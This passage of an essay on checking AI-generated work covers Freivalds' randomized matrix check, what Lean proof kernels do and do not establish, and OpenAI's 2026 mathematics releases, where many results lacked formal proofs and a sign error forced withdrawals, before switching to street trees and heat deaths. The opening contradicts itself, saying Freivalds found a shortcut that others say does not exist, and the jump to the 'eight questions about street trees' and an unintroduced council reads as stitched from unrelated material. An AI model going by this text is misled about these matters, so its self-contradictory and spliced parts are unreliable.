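How hard an answer is to check can depend on whether the checker knows a shortcut. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found one for checking the product of two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, though Lu and colleagues write that none exists. Multiplying two tables of 100 by 100 numbers in the ordinary way takes a million multiplications. To check the result, one can multiply the second table by a random column of zeros and ones, multiply the first table by the column that results, and see whether this matches the claimed product multiplied by the original random column. This takes about 30,000 multiplications and exposes a wrong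 product at least half the time, so ten random columns would miss one less than once in a thousand. The method saves little on the small tables that a language model can multiply in writing.

Proofs in advanced mathematics are usually written arguments that can't be checked quickly. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. The research organisation Epoch AI avoids this difficulty by limiting its collection of unsolved problems to those where a program can check any proposed solution. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* explains that AI systems have become better at evaluating written mathematics but are unreliable on advanced material.

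### What a machine-checked proof establishes

In a formal language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof and accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules. If a correctly working kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the file. Such a kernel will catch a sign error in the middle of an argument, which a tired referee can easily miss.

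The kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses the claim that people care about. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at zero, and subtraction stops there, so 3 − 5 is 0. If "the budget minus the cost is never negative" is written with these numbers, it can be proved even if the council overspends. An author can also add an axiom that assumes the hard part, or state a theorem with conditions that nothing satisfies, from which any conclusion follows.

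Checking for such problems is much less work than checking the proof. OpenAI released an earlier batch of results in August, which it describes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, that release included a file listing twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each. A mathematician could therefore check whether the formal version matched the intended one by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so human mathematicians still needed to do that reading.

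OpenAI's October release is a harder case, because only 42% of its main results had a Lean proof. According to Infobae, the company calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company promises to fix any mistakes in the unformalized results quickly, and to publish the corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results went out without full verification. The share without a Lean proof was 58%, so the representative may have been rounding or counting another kind of check.

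The blogger thezvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew had no Lean proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, wasn't surprised that one sign error had spread to all three. He thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the mistake, but Infobae's later article credits outside experts.

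Thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more by now. This argument depends on how hard they have looked. He was writing soon after the release, and the list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts in his own field and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one was formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. If few people can bear to read a proof, the lack of reported errors is weak evidence that it has none. Andrew Sutherland, who had asked OpenAI to publish the model's failures, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the proofs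 without a Lean version.

A Lean proof also doesn't show whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. It doesn't show how the model found the proof either. OpenAI told Scientific American that a single prompt to a single agent had produced nearly every paper. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's advice to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

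People can check a proof only if they can see it. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had solved part of another famous problem, about the Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so everyone else has only the announcement until they release it.

### The step that needs new data

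The fourth of the eight questions about street trees is how many trees each large city planted and what its rate of heat deaths was. No conversation with this model or any other can answer it for the summers of 2027 to 2029.

Suppose two countries have identical written records up to today, but the trees that cities have planted since 2017 will reduce heat deaths over the next three summers in only one of them. A model trained on those records has the same weights in both countries, so it gives any particular answer with the same probability in both. The same is true of a second model, a search of existing documents or a program that analyses existing data. Because their answers are equally likely in both countries, they can't help the council work out which one it is in. Further questions may usefully bring out more of what people already know about shade, heat and old age, but once the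 council has all of that knowledge, it can tell the two countries apart only by using the death records from those summers.

If the council has to vote this year, it can fall back on older death records, but wealth could still explain any pattern in them.

An experiment would largely remove that doubt. The council can't plant every street at once, so it could draw lots to decide which half of its streets get trees first. With hundreds of streets assigned by chance, the two halves should be about equally rich. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in heat deaths at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would have to record about 1,400 deaths in each half. In a city with 40 heat deaths a summer, that would take 70 years.

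The model wrote its sentence about street trees in a few seconds, but checking the pattern would take a few summers even with data pooled from fifty cities. Trees weren't assigned to those cities at random, so differences in wealth could again explain the pattern. The council could get a quicker result by putting thermometers on both sets of streets. By the end of one summer, it would know how much the trees had cooled the streets, but not whether anyone had lived longer as a result.
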